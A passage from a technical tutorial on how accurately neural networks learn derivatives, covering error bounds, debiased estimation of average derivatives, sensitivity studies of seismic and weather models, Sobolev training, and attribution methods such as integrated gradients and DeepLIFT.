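The function f(x) = x + sin(2πx)/(2π), from the section on linearity, equals x at every whole number, where its derivative is 2, and at 0.5, 1.5 and so on, where its derivative is 0. Suppose the true relation is y = x, whose derivative is 1 everywhere, and the test data contain only these values of x. A network that had learned f would make no errors on the test data, but its derivative would be wrong by 1 at every data point.

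A test point at x = 0.25 would reveal this network's error, because f is off by 0.16 there. But adding test points doesn't solve the problem in general, because shrinking the ripples' width and height by the same factor brings the value error as close to zero as we like without reducing the derivative error.

### How smoothness limits the error

Short ripples need sharp bends, so a limit on bending also limits the derivative error. Write e(x) for the network's output minus the true value. Suppose that the size of e is at most M₀ everywhere, and the size of its second derivative at most M₂. Landau's inequality then gives

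|e′(x)| ≤ √(2M₀M₂)

The proof compares the errors on either side of x:

1. By Taylor's theorem, e(x + h) equals e(x) + h e′(x) plus a remainder of at most h²M₂/2, and e(x − h) equals e(x) − h e′(x) plus a remainder of at most the same size.
2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 2h gives |e′(x)| ≤ M₀/h + hM₂/2.
3. The step h = √(2M₀/M₂) makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and its value is then √(2M₀M₂).

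For the function f, M₀ is 1/(2π) and M₂ is 2π, so the bound is √2, or about 1.41, and the actual error in the derivative reaches 1. Making the ripples a hundred times shorter and shallower divides M₀ by 100 and multiplies M₂ by 100, so the bound doesn't change.

For the commuter in the section on elasticities, the true probability of taking public transport is 0.121 at 55 minutes and falls by 0.0048 per minute. Suppose a network's probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth at every travel time, which would be excellent, and the curvature of the error is at most 0.0002, about the same as the true curve's. Landau's inequality then allows a derivative error of √(2 × 0.01 × 0.0002) = 0.002 per minute, or 42 per cent of the true derivative. The elasticity could therefore be anywhere from about −1.3 to −3.1 instead of −2.18, even before counting the error in the probability itself. This helps to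 explain how the 100 Singapore networks could give similar market shares but different elasticities.

For a given limit on curvature, the bound on the derivative error is proportional to the square root of the value error, so the value error has to fall to a quarter to halve the bound. The proof also uses points a step h away on both sides of x, where h is 10 minutes in the example. At the edge of the data, only one side is available, and the bound rises by 41 per cent to 2√(M₀M₂).

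An analyst can't establish M₂ from test data, because the curvature of the error is the network's curvature minus the true function's. Software can calculate the network's curvature if the network is smooth, but the analyst has to assume something about the true function's curvature. In a ReLU network the slope jumps at the bends, so M₂ is infinite. A similar bound holds if we replace hM₂/2 with the largest change in the error's slope within a distance h.

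The error in a slope over a finite step has a bound that does not depend on how smooth the curve is. If the network's probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth, its slope between 45 and 65 minutes is within 0.02/20 = 0.001 per minute of the true slope. This is another reason to prefer an arc elasticity for a planned fare rise, provided the rise is large compared with the network's errors.

### Theorems about learning derivatives

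Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives together, as closely as we like, given enough hidden units. Hornik (1991) showed that this holds under very general conditions, mainly that the activation function is sufficiently smooth. A later proof shows that ReLU networks can approximate a function's values and first derivatives.

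These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The same networks can also approximate the rippled functions, which fit the data just as well.

*On learning the derivatives of an unknown mapping with multilayer feedforward networks* (Gallant and White, 1992) proves that least-squares training recovers both a function and its derivatives in the limit as the number of hidden units and the size of the training set increase together. The paper illustrates the result by recovering the equation of a chaotic system from a sequence of its states.

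Their proof uses an earlier result of Gallant's, and a related paper on demand shows what such results have to assume. In *An Elasticity can be Estimated Consistently without a Priori Knowledge*, Elbadawi, Gallant and Souza (1983) asked whether economists can estimate price elasticities from observed demand without knowing the formula behind it. The translog, a standard formula that is quadratic in the logarithms of prices, can't in general give the correct elasticities, however much data there is. Elbadawi and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to a quadratic function, using more waves as the data grow.

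The counterexample is also made of waves, so the theorem has to exclude short, steep ones. Elbadawi and colleagues assume that elasticities "cannot oscillate wildly" over the region of interest. Specifically, the working-paper version, by El Badawi, Gallant and Souza (1982), requires the true function's derivatives up to at least the third order to stay below a fixed bound, and its first derivatives to stay away from zero. The fitted function must meet the same limits. Under these conditions, and a few technical ones, the largest error in the elasticity in the region tends to zero.

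They call the assumption innocuous, arguing that anyone who believed elasticities varied so extremely would see little point in estimating them. The assumption is reasonable for a market, but ordinary network training doesn't limit the fitted function this way, so the theorem doesn't cover networks trained that way. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error for any particular amount of data.

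*Semi-Supervised Deep Sobolev Regression* (2024) applies the limit when training deep networks, by adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the loss. It also uses hidden units that square their positive inputs, which avoids the corners of ReLUs. The penalty doesn't depend on outcomes, so the analyst can also apply it at input points where the outcome is unknown. The paper calls such a penalty "imperative" for accurate derivatives, which is too strong, since the fixed bounds of Elbadawi and colleagues also produce accurate derivatives.

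A penalty on gradients also makes them too small. If the true relation is y = 2x and x has a variance of 1, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared slope lowers the fitted slope to 2/1.1, or about 1.82. The penalty's weight therefore has to shrink as the amount of data grows, as it does in *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026).

That paper also quotes a guaranteed rate from earlier work on penalised regression, under which the error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(d + 4s)), where n is the number of data points, d the number of inputs, and s the number of derivatives that the true function has. With s = 2 and two inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 32 times as much data. With 25 inputs, as in the Singapore survey, it takes about 93,000 times as much. The paper proves a faster rate for its own problem, and networks can do better than their guarantees,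 but the quoted rate gives little assurance to an analyst with 5,050 answers.

### Why an average derivative is easier to estimate

Ripples that ruin the derivative at each point mostly cancel when we average it. Let g be the true function, t the input of interest, and q the probability density of the inputs. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the function to the density. *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* (2021) writes the result as a weighted average of the function's values:

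E[∂g/∂t] = E[α g], where α = −(∂q/∂t)/q

The weight α is called the Riesz representer. For a standard normal input, α equals t, and the formula is Stein's lemma from the section on linearity.

The right-hand side contains no derivative of g. An error in the network's values therefore changes the average derivative by at most the root mean square of the error times the root mean square of α. For a standard normal input, the root mean square of α is 1. If x has this distribution, the derivative of f is wrong by up to 1 at individual points, but its average is wrong by only about 0.000000003.

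This works only if the inputs have a density that falls smoothly to zero at the edges. If x takes only whole-number values, the average derivative of f is 2, which is as wrong as the derivative at each point. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average derivative is g(1) − g(0), which depends only on the values at the two edges. A network can get both values wrong with hardly any effect on its average error.

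Correlated inputs also weaken the guarantee, because the data contain fewer cases in which one input changes without the other. For two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.99, the root mean square of α is about 7, so the same error in the network's values can cause about seven times as much error in the average derivative as it could with uncorrelated inputs.

### A confidence interval for the average

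Debiased machine learning corrects the network's average derivative and attaches a confidence interval to it. The estimate is the average, over the data, of

∂ĝ/∂t + α̂ × (y − ĝ)

where ĝ is the trained network, y the observed outcome and α̂ an estimate of α. The first term is the network's own derivative. The second uses the network's remaining errors to correct it.

Suppose that t is standard normal and the true relation is 2t plus noise, but training with a penalty produced ĝ = 1.8t. The average derivative of the network is 1.8. With α̂ = t, the correction averages E[t × 0.2t] = 0.2, which brings the estimate to 2. If α̂ is slightly wrong too, say 0.9t, the correction is 0.18 and the estimate is 1.98. In general, the remaining bias is

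E[(α − α̂)(ĝ − g)]

This bias is the average of a product of two errors, so if both errors are 0.1, it is at most 0.01. It is zero if either estimate is exact.

The interval is based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the corrected terms divided by the square root of the number of data points. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 data points, the standard error in the example is 0.0104 and the 95 per cent interval is about 2 ± 0.02.

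Estimating α from its definition would require estimating a density and its derivative, which is hard with many inputs. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Riesz Regression* (2021) avoids this by choosing the function α̂ that minimises the average of α̂² − 2 ∂α̂/∂t. Up to a constant, this average is the mean squared distance between α̂ and the true α, so minimising it finds the closest α̂ without needing to know α. In the example, setting α̂ = ct gives c² − 2c, which is smallest at c = 1. RieszNet learns both α̂ and ĝ with a neural network. To keep overfitting from distorting the interval, analysts usually fit both on one part of the data and average the corrected terms over another.

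An average elasticity needs a further step because it divides by the output, so it isn't a weighted average of the function's values. One solution is to model the logarithm of the outcome as a function of the logarithm of the price, because the average derivative of that function is already an elasticity. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Smooth Functionals of Nonparametric M-Estimands* (2025) instead extends the method to quantities that depend on the function in other smooth ways, and still requires only two learning tasks, one for the function and one for the weight. For a planned change of fixed size, *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) includes the average shift effect, which doesn't involve a derivative. It is the average change in the outcome if everyone's input moved by the same amount.

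The interval describes the relation in the population, not the network. It also covers only the average response, so a planner interested in one group of travellers would have to run the analysis for that group. The interval is valid only if both learned functions are accurate enough that the product of their errors is negligible, which the data can't fully confirm.

### Seismic waves

Physical simulations offer a direct test, because physicists can calculate the true derivatives from the equations. The answer matters especially to weather researchers, because forecasting centres use derivatives of their models to fit the models to observations, and the code that computes these derivatives is hard to write. Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues reasoned in *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks* that if a network accurately emulates part of a weather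 model, differentiating the network gives the derivatives of that part with little extra work.

Yu, Cai and Liu (2026), in *Physical Sensitivity Kernels Can Emerge in Data-Driven Forward Models*, tested this reasoning on surface waves, the earthquake waves that travel along the ground. Waves with longer periods reach deeper, so their speeds depend on deeper rock. The sensitivity kernel for a given period is an input gradient, the derivative of the wave's speed with respect to the rock's properties at each depth.

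Yu and colleagues generated a large set of artificial Earth models, each a profile of seismic velocities and density down to 150 km. They used a conventional solver to calculate the speeds of the two types of surface wave, Rayleigh and Love, at periods from 2 to 60 seconds. They then trained a network to predict these speeds from the profiles, without giving it any derivatives, and compared its input gradients with the theoretical kernels.

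| Period (seconds) | Rayleigh: error in speed | Rayleigh: correlation with true kernel | Love: error in speed | Love: correlation with true kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 0.61% | 0.98 | 0.67% | 0.98 |
| 5–10 | 0.73% | 0.98 | 0.56% | 0.98 |
| 10–20 | 0.78% | 0.96 | 0.62% | 0.97 |
| 20–30 | 0.65% | 0.90 | 0.84% | 0.95 |
| 30–45 | 0.53% | 0.79 | 0.73% | 0.90 |
| 45–60 | 0.34% | 0.61 | 0.42% | 0.79 |

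At periods up to 20 seconds, the network's derivatives are very accurate, even though it was trained only on values. The derivatives are worst at the longest periods, where the predictions are most accurate. Using prediction error to decide which kernels to trust would therefore favor the least accurate ones.

Yu and colleagues also report cosine similarity, which is 0.82 for the longest Rayleigh periods, where the correlation is 0.61. Correlation is the better test of shape here because it subtracts each kernel's mean before comparing them. Cosine similarity does not, so two mostly positive kernels can score high just because their signs match.

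They attribute the decline to the breadth of the long-period kernels. Long-period waves respond a little to rock at many depths, so quite different Earth models produce nearly the same speed. A network can therefore assign the sensitivity to the wrong depths, or give it the wrong sign, and still predict the speed almost as accurately. The absolute errors in the derivatives were small at all periods, but a small error is proportionally larger where the true derivative is also small.

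Some of the errors came from the choice of training examples. At intermediate and long periods, the gradients had a peak near a depth of 70 km that theory doesn't predict. The peaks of the true kernels move deeper as the period grows, but this one stayed at the same depth. Many of the training models had an imposed layer of slow rock at about that depth. When Yu and colleagues trained on models without this layer, the peak disappeared. They used the same Earth model to compare the gradients, so the peak came from the training set rather than the rock being examined.

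The flawed gradients were still good enough to recover the main features of the true Earth models in tests on artificial data. Yu and colleagues started from a wrong model and used the network's gradients to adjust it until the predicted speeds matched the data. This is a much easier test than matching the kernels, because each adjustment only has to reduce the error, and later adjustments can correct earlier ones.

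### A storm and a tank of fluid

The weather is a harder case. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. They ran SFNO, a network that forecasts the global weather six hours ahead, six times in a row to get a 36-hour forecast. They then differentiated the forecast wind energy over the Bay of Biscay with respect to the initial weather.

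An earlier study had calculated the same kind of sensitivity with an adjoint, a program that carries derivatives backwards through a physics-based model, as a backward pass does through a network. Both methods identified a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal and the same S-shaped pattern in the wind. The storm strengthened when Baño-Medina and colleagues changed the starting conditions along the network's gradient and weakened when they made the opposite change, as in the physics-based model.

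But the network's gradients were coarser, and they depended heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels. They also showed a response to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this response. The storm was in the training data, although it made up only 0.01 per cent of the examples.

Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models used different starting data, variables and grids, so a mismatch might not come from an error in the network, and a single storm can't show how often the patterns match. A gradient describes only small changes around one forecast, whichever program computes it, so the network's sensitivities are first-order like the adjoint's, although Baño-Medina and colleagues suggest that they are free of the adjoint's assumption of linearity.

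Two other weather models had less accurate derivatives. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined GraphCast, a pure network, and NeuralGCM, which combines networks with physical equations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises the version of that study published in 2026. GraphCast lacked the upstream sensitivity that physics predicts and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold, while NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one height to the next. The software differentiated both models exactly, so the faults lay in what the models had learned.

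To remove the doubt about mismatched models, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, simulated a simple system, a two-dimensional layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above, and derived the adjoint from the same simulation. They trained four types of network on 50 simulations, with the same loss and training schedule, and tested them on 20 more. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12 per cent even after 100 steps.

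Chen and colleagues then differentiated the average temperature of a small region after 20 steps with respect to the temperatures and velocities at earlier times.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Error of gradient, relative to true gradient | Cosine similarity with true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
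| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

A gradient of zeros everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1, and three of the four networks did worse. Their positive similarities show that they had learned something, but their gradients were too large and too scattered. The second-best forecaster's gradients were no more accurate than the worst forecaster's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the design of each network may explain these errors, but say that these explanations are hypotheses that still need to be tested separately.

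They also nudged the starting conditions by finite amounts and ran each network forward. Each network responded as its own gradient predicted, but differently from the simulation. Checking gradients by finite differences, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) does for climate networks, therefore can't show whether a network's derivatives match those of the system it models. A successful check confirms only that the software differentiated the network correctly and that the step was small enough.

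The same limitation affects the second half of their study, on a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. No matched adjoint exists in this case, so Chen and colleagues relied on three indirect checks. The gradients were stable across 11 El Niño events, they predicted the network's response to finite changes, and they agreed with what oceanographers know about how these events develop. Only the third check compares the network with anything outside it, and the researchers already expected that pattern.

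Higgs and colleagues examined where a network's derivatives are inaccurate, using the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables whose state moves around two lobes and sometimes crosses between them. Their ReLU network explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the system's state a short time ahead. Its derivatives matched the true ones best in the unstable corridor between the lobes and worst within the stable lobes, although its forecasts were more accurate there.

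Their explanation resembles the one for long-period waves. Where the system is stable, a wrong derivative does little harm to the forecast, because small differences in the starting state stay small. But a network must get the main direction of growth right to forecast well where the system is unstable. Part of the pattern may also come from their measure, which compares the directions of the two Jacobians. In the corridor, a single large response dominates the comparison, so a network that gets that response right scores well even if the rest of its Jacobian is wrong.

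### Training on the derivatives themselves

If the true derivatives are available, the training can use them. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) adds the derivative errors to the loss:

loss = average of (f − y)² + λ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the true derivative with respect to input i and λ sets how much the derivatives count. Each example now supplies one value and as many derivatives as there are inputs. Training has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass like the one for the Hessian.

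Sobolev training needs derivatives to train on. These can come from a simulation with an adjoint or from another network, as in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) notes that Sobolev training often needs less data and gives better predictions on new data.

It would rule out the function f, because the derivative at each whole number is 2 and the target is 1. But x + (1 − cos(2πx))/(2π) has the right value and the right derivative at every whole number, and its derivative at x = 0.25 is 2 instead of 1. Derivative data remove the error at the training points, but the derivatives can still be wrong between them, so the analyst should test the derivatives at points that the training didn't use.

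A perfect fit to the derivatives supplied in training is weak evidence that a network's derivatives are accurate elsewhere. *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any values and any directional derivatives at its training points, even random ones, as long as the points are far enough apart.

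*Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives* (2022) reports that in practice ReLU networks learn derivatives poorly, while networks with wave-shaped activations fit them well. One likely reason is that a ReLU network's Jacobian, which is W₂D₁W₁ in the hand-worked network, contains no biases. A small change in a bias almost never alters the derivatives at a data point, so the derivative part of the loss doesn't adjust the biases, even though they help determine where the network bends. When true derivatives aren't available, the paper approximates them from neighbouring pixels. This works for images because the pixels lie close together on a grid and contain little noise.

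In travel surveys, nobody observes the derivative of a commuter's probability of taking the bus, and each person usually answers only a few questions. An analyst could train the network on derivatives from a logit model, but the network would then learn the logit model's elasticities. Even in physics, where adjoints exist, Chen and colleagues leave open whether training on sensitivities can improve a network's sensitivities without making its forecasts worse.

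## Why a small derivative does not show that an input is unused

Even an accurate derivative describes only small changes around the point where the analyst calculated it. An analyst who wants to drop an input may nevertheless reason like this:

1. At every data point, the derivative of the output with respect to the input is close to zero.
2. A small change in the input therefore hardly changes the output at any of these points.
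3. The output therefore doesn't depend on the input.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 needs three more assumptions: that large changes behave like small ones, that the data points represent everything between them, and that changing one input at a time reveals every effect. Each assumption can fail even when the derivative is near zero at every data point, so the problem is not only that positive and negative derivatives can cancel in the mean.

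### Saturation, thresholds and redundancy

An input is saturated when it has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0 and rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1. At x = 2 the ReLU term is 0, so the output is 1 and the derivative is 0. If every data point lies above 1, all the derivatives are zero, and fixing x at 2 would not change any prediction for those data. But for a new case with x = 0, fixing x at 2 would change the prediction from 0 to 1.

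Sampled derivatives can miss a threshold even when the data cover the whole range. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−50(x − 3))), which rises steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 around x = 3, and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. The derivative peaks at 12.5 and exceeds 1 per cent of that peak only within 0.12 of the centre, which is 4 per cent of the range. The chance that 20 random points all miss this zone is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 per cent. When they do, their mean derivative is usually below 0.001, although the mean over the whole range is 0.167. It takes 74 points to bring the chance of a miss below 5 per cent. Comparing outputs would reveal the dependence with far fewer points, because the chance that even 20 points all fall on the same side of the threshold is about one in 500,000.

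Two inputs are redundant when either one is enough to produce the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with the output 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. An analyst who dropped both inputs because each looked unused would lose the whole effect.

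### Saturation in real networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in three trained networks. They scaled all the pixels of 30 random ImageNet photographs from black up to their real values. The top class's probability in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, levelled off for all 30 photographs, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax and the activity of the inner layers also levelled off, so the softmax was not the only cause.

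The second network predicted the next word in a text. In 20 passages, the numbers that represent the first ten words were scaled up to full strength. In 19 of the 20, the probability of the next word started near zero and was flat by the time the words reached full strength. The third network predicted whether a molecule acts on a biological target. For 25 active molecules, its output was flat only over about the last tenth of the scaling.

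This is good evidence that whole inputs saturate, but weaker evidence that single pixels do. The slope of each curve is the sum of every pixel's derivative times its value, so large positive and negative terms can cancel. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the magnitude of the input gradient of Inception-v3, a later image classifier, stayed well above zero where the class score was nearly constant. Some flatness as brightness changes is also desirable, because a good classifier should recognise a dim photograph.

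Saturation may also be less common in simpler tasks. Shrikumar and colleagues compared how well different scores identified the pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Gradient-times-input did about as well as a method designed to handle saturation, which they take as a sign that saturation is uncommon in that task.

### Integrated gradients

That method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the 2016 paper. The formula, with x′ as the baseline and α as the position on the line from x′ to the actual input x, is:

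IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the line passes through the points 2α. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For the redundant inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0), the same calculation gives each input a score of ½.

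The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, and each term in the sum integrates to the score of one input.

The two methods can give very different scores for the same input. The language model gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The derivative-based score for "more" was −0.0009, but the integrated gradients score was 0.66.

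Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the output. This check would catch large errors in the steep-threshold example. With a baseline of 0, an input of 6 and 20 equal steps, one point lands exactly on the threshold, and their formula gives a score of 3.75 instead of 1. Using the midpoints of the steps gives 0.02, because every point misses the threshold. With 300 steps, the score is 1.00.

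### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences. The analyst picks a reference input, which plays the same role as the baseline, and runs both it and the actual input through the network. For each activation function, the basic version (the Rescale rule) divides the difference in the function's output by the difference in its input. The backward pass then multiplies these ratios as it would multiply derivatives.

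In the saturated example, with a reference of 0 and an input of 2:

| Step | At the reference | At the input | Difference | Ratio to the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the ratios is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1. The score is nonzero even though the ReLU's slope at the input is zero, because the backward pass multiplies by the ReLU's nonzero ratio instead of its slope. This takes a single backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs one for every point on the line.

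The disadvantage is that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two forms have equal outputs for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for the first form and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the derivatives of the function as a whole.

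### Changing the input by a realistic amount

The most direct test is to change the input by an amount that matters in practice, perhaps ten minutes for a travel time, and run the network again. Trying several values is safer, because the output may rise and then fall back.

The table compares the methods, using zero as the baseline and as the value an input is reset to. It also includes min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. RevealCancel is a version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

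| Method | Saturated x at 2 | Redundant x₁ at (1, 1) | x₂ in min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output after resetting the input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Resetting one input at a time misses redundancy, and integrated gradients misses an input that the minimum depends on. Using both methods would catch all three cases. To find redundancy by resetting alone, the analyst has to reset inputs in groups. A picture has too many pairs of pixels to try them all, so the analyst has to choose the groups using knowledge of the subject, such as which pixels belong to the same object.

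Resetting can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Srinivas and Fleuret found that blacking out random pixels in photographs changed an image network's output about as much as blacking out the pixels that several methods had ranked highest. They attributed this to the artificial edges that black pixels create.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if the network's slope has a known limit, running it on enough random values will detect a dependence of a given size with a probability as close to 1 as we like. In their example, if changing ten inputs by 5 per cent moves the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 runs give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect when the slope limit is 1. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

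A finite change can also be used for only the part of a network that saturates. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a gradient-based estimate of how replacing one of a language model's internal values would change its output. The estimate missed important values that feed into attention, the step that uses a softmax to weight information from different words, because the softmax was often saturated. The researchers recalculated the softmax with the replacement value and used gradients only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, this method missed far fewer important values and added less compute than two forward passes.

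### The price: a baseline and a path

Computing a derivative requires only a network and an input, but these alternatives also require a baseline to compare the input with. In the saturated example, integrated gradients gives x = 2 a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with any baseline above 1. An input equal to its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black pixels of a photograph score zero even if the network depends on them to recognise a black cat.

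The choice of baseline also matters in real networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on how well it identified important pixels in 500 ImageNet pictures. The score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Many problems have no neutral input. Higgs and colleagues point out that the Lorenz system never visits its all-zero state, and that for weather the baseline could be the average for the time of year or another forecast.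 *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the data. This makes the scores more stable, but the analyst still has to choose the set of baselines.

The path matters as well. For min(x₁, x₂), consider three ways of moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3):

- Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets the whole score of 1.
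- If x₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ gets the whole score.
- If x₂ moves first, x₁ gets the whole score.

Averaging the last two paths gives each input ½. This is the Shapley–Shubik method, which economists use to share costs. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. They concede that the choice between their method and Shapley–Shubik is somewhat subjective.

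A straight line can also pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, training has not constrained the derivatives. Much of the line may also lie in the saturated region that the method was meant to avoid. Miglani and colleagues split the line at the point where the output had completed 90 per cent of its rise. Over 2,500 pictures, Inception-v3 reached this point after 28 per cent of the line on average. The scores from the rest of the line were noisier and had about 2.5 times the total magnitude of those from the first part, though they accounted for only a tenth of the rise. Leaving them out improved the ranking of pixels from 0.249 to 0.284 on a test that removes the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels in turn. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) instead concentrates on the part of the line where the output changes, and *IG2*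 (2024) uses a curved path that avoids the flat part.

Integrated gradients also require a lot of computation for large models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that applying them to the internal parts of a language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 25 GPU-days per task. The paper instead proposes adding a second-derivative correction to the gradient, which takes less computation. A single correction can't help at x = 2 in the saturated example, because the second derivative is also zero there. The paper's version with several steps can help, because it recalculates the derivatives along the way.

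### A zero score has the same weakness

Integrated gradients gives an unused input a score of zero, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls "dummy". The converse is false, so a score of zero is not enough reason to drop an input. With a single input, the score is f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For f(x) = |x − 1| at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, both outputs are 1 and the score is zero, but the derivative at x = 2 is 1.

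Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for methods whose scores add up to the change in output and which treat each input of an additive function separately. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages the effect of including an input over all combinations of the others. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some network has both, so without further assumptions about the network, we can't tell from the score whether the output responds to a small change in the input, or in which direction.

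They also tested trained networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. The tasks were to determine whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input, for changes of up to 10 per cent of the input's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better than both on some of the tabular data, but no better on images. These tasks concern changes near the actual input, which favours plain gradients. A test of which inputs made the output differ from its value at a distant baseline would favour integrated gradients.

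### Why one score per input can't do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that this conflict is unavoidable. They defined two properties that a set of scores, one per input, might be expected to have:

- Weak dependence: wherever the network is a single linear function, the scores are the same at every point and depend only on that function's weights and bias.
- Completeness: the scores and the input together are enough to recover the output. In the version with a baseline, the scores at both points, together with the points themselves, are enough to recover the difference between the two outputs.

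Integrated gradients is complete, unlike the input gradient, but it lacks the input gradient's weak dependence, as the hand-worked network shows. At (2, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 1), the network is the same linear function, with an input gradient of (−0.5, 2.5). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ scores of 0.9, 0.15 and −0.48 at these points. The first two are positive, although raising x₁ lowers the output at all three points.

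The proof that no method can have both properties, in general, compares two counts. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, but there are only D scores. Under weak dependence, two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores. Completeness would then require them to have the same output at every point of the region, which is impossible because they are different functions. (Strictly, the argument also requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise, a contrived rule could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.)

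With a baseline, the same argument applies to the biases of two linear pieces, one at the input and one at the baseline. The argument fails if the network has no biases or if both points lie on the same piece, because the input gradients are then enough to recover the difference in output.

Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring the biases as well as the inputs. In the saturated example at x = 2, the input scores 0 and the constant 1 at the front of the formula receives the whole output as its score. These scores satisfy both properties, but they give an analyst deciding whether to drop x no more information than the derivative did.

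### When a zero derivative is enough

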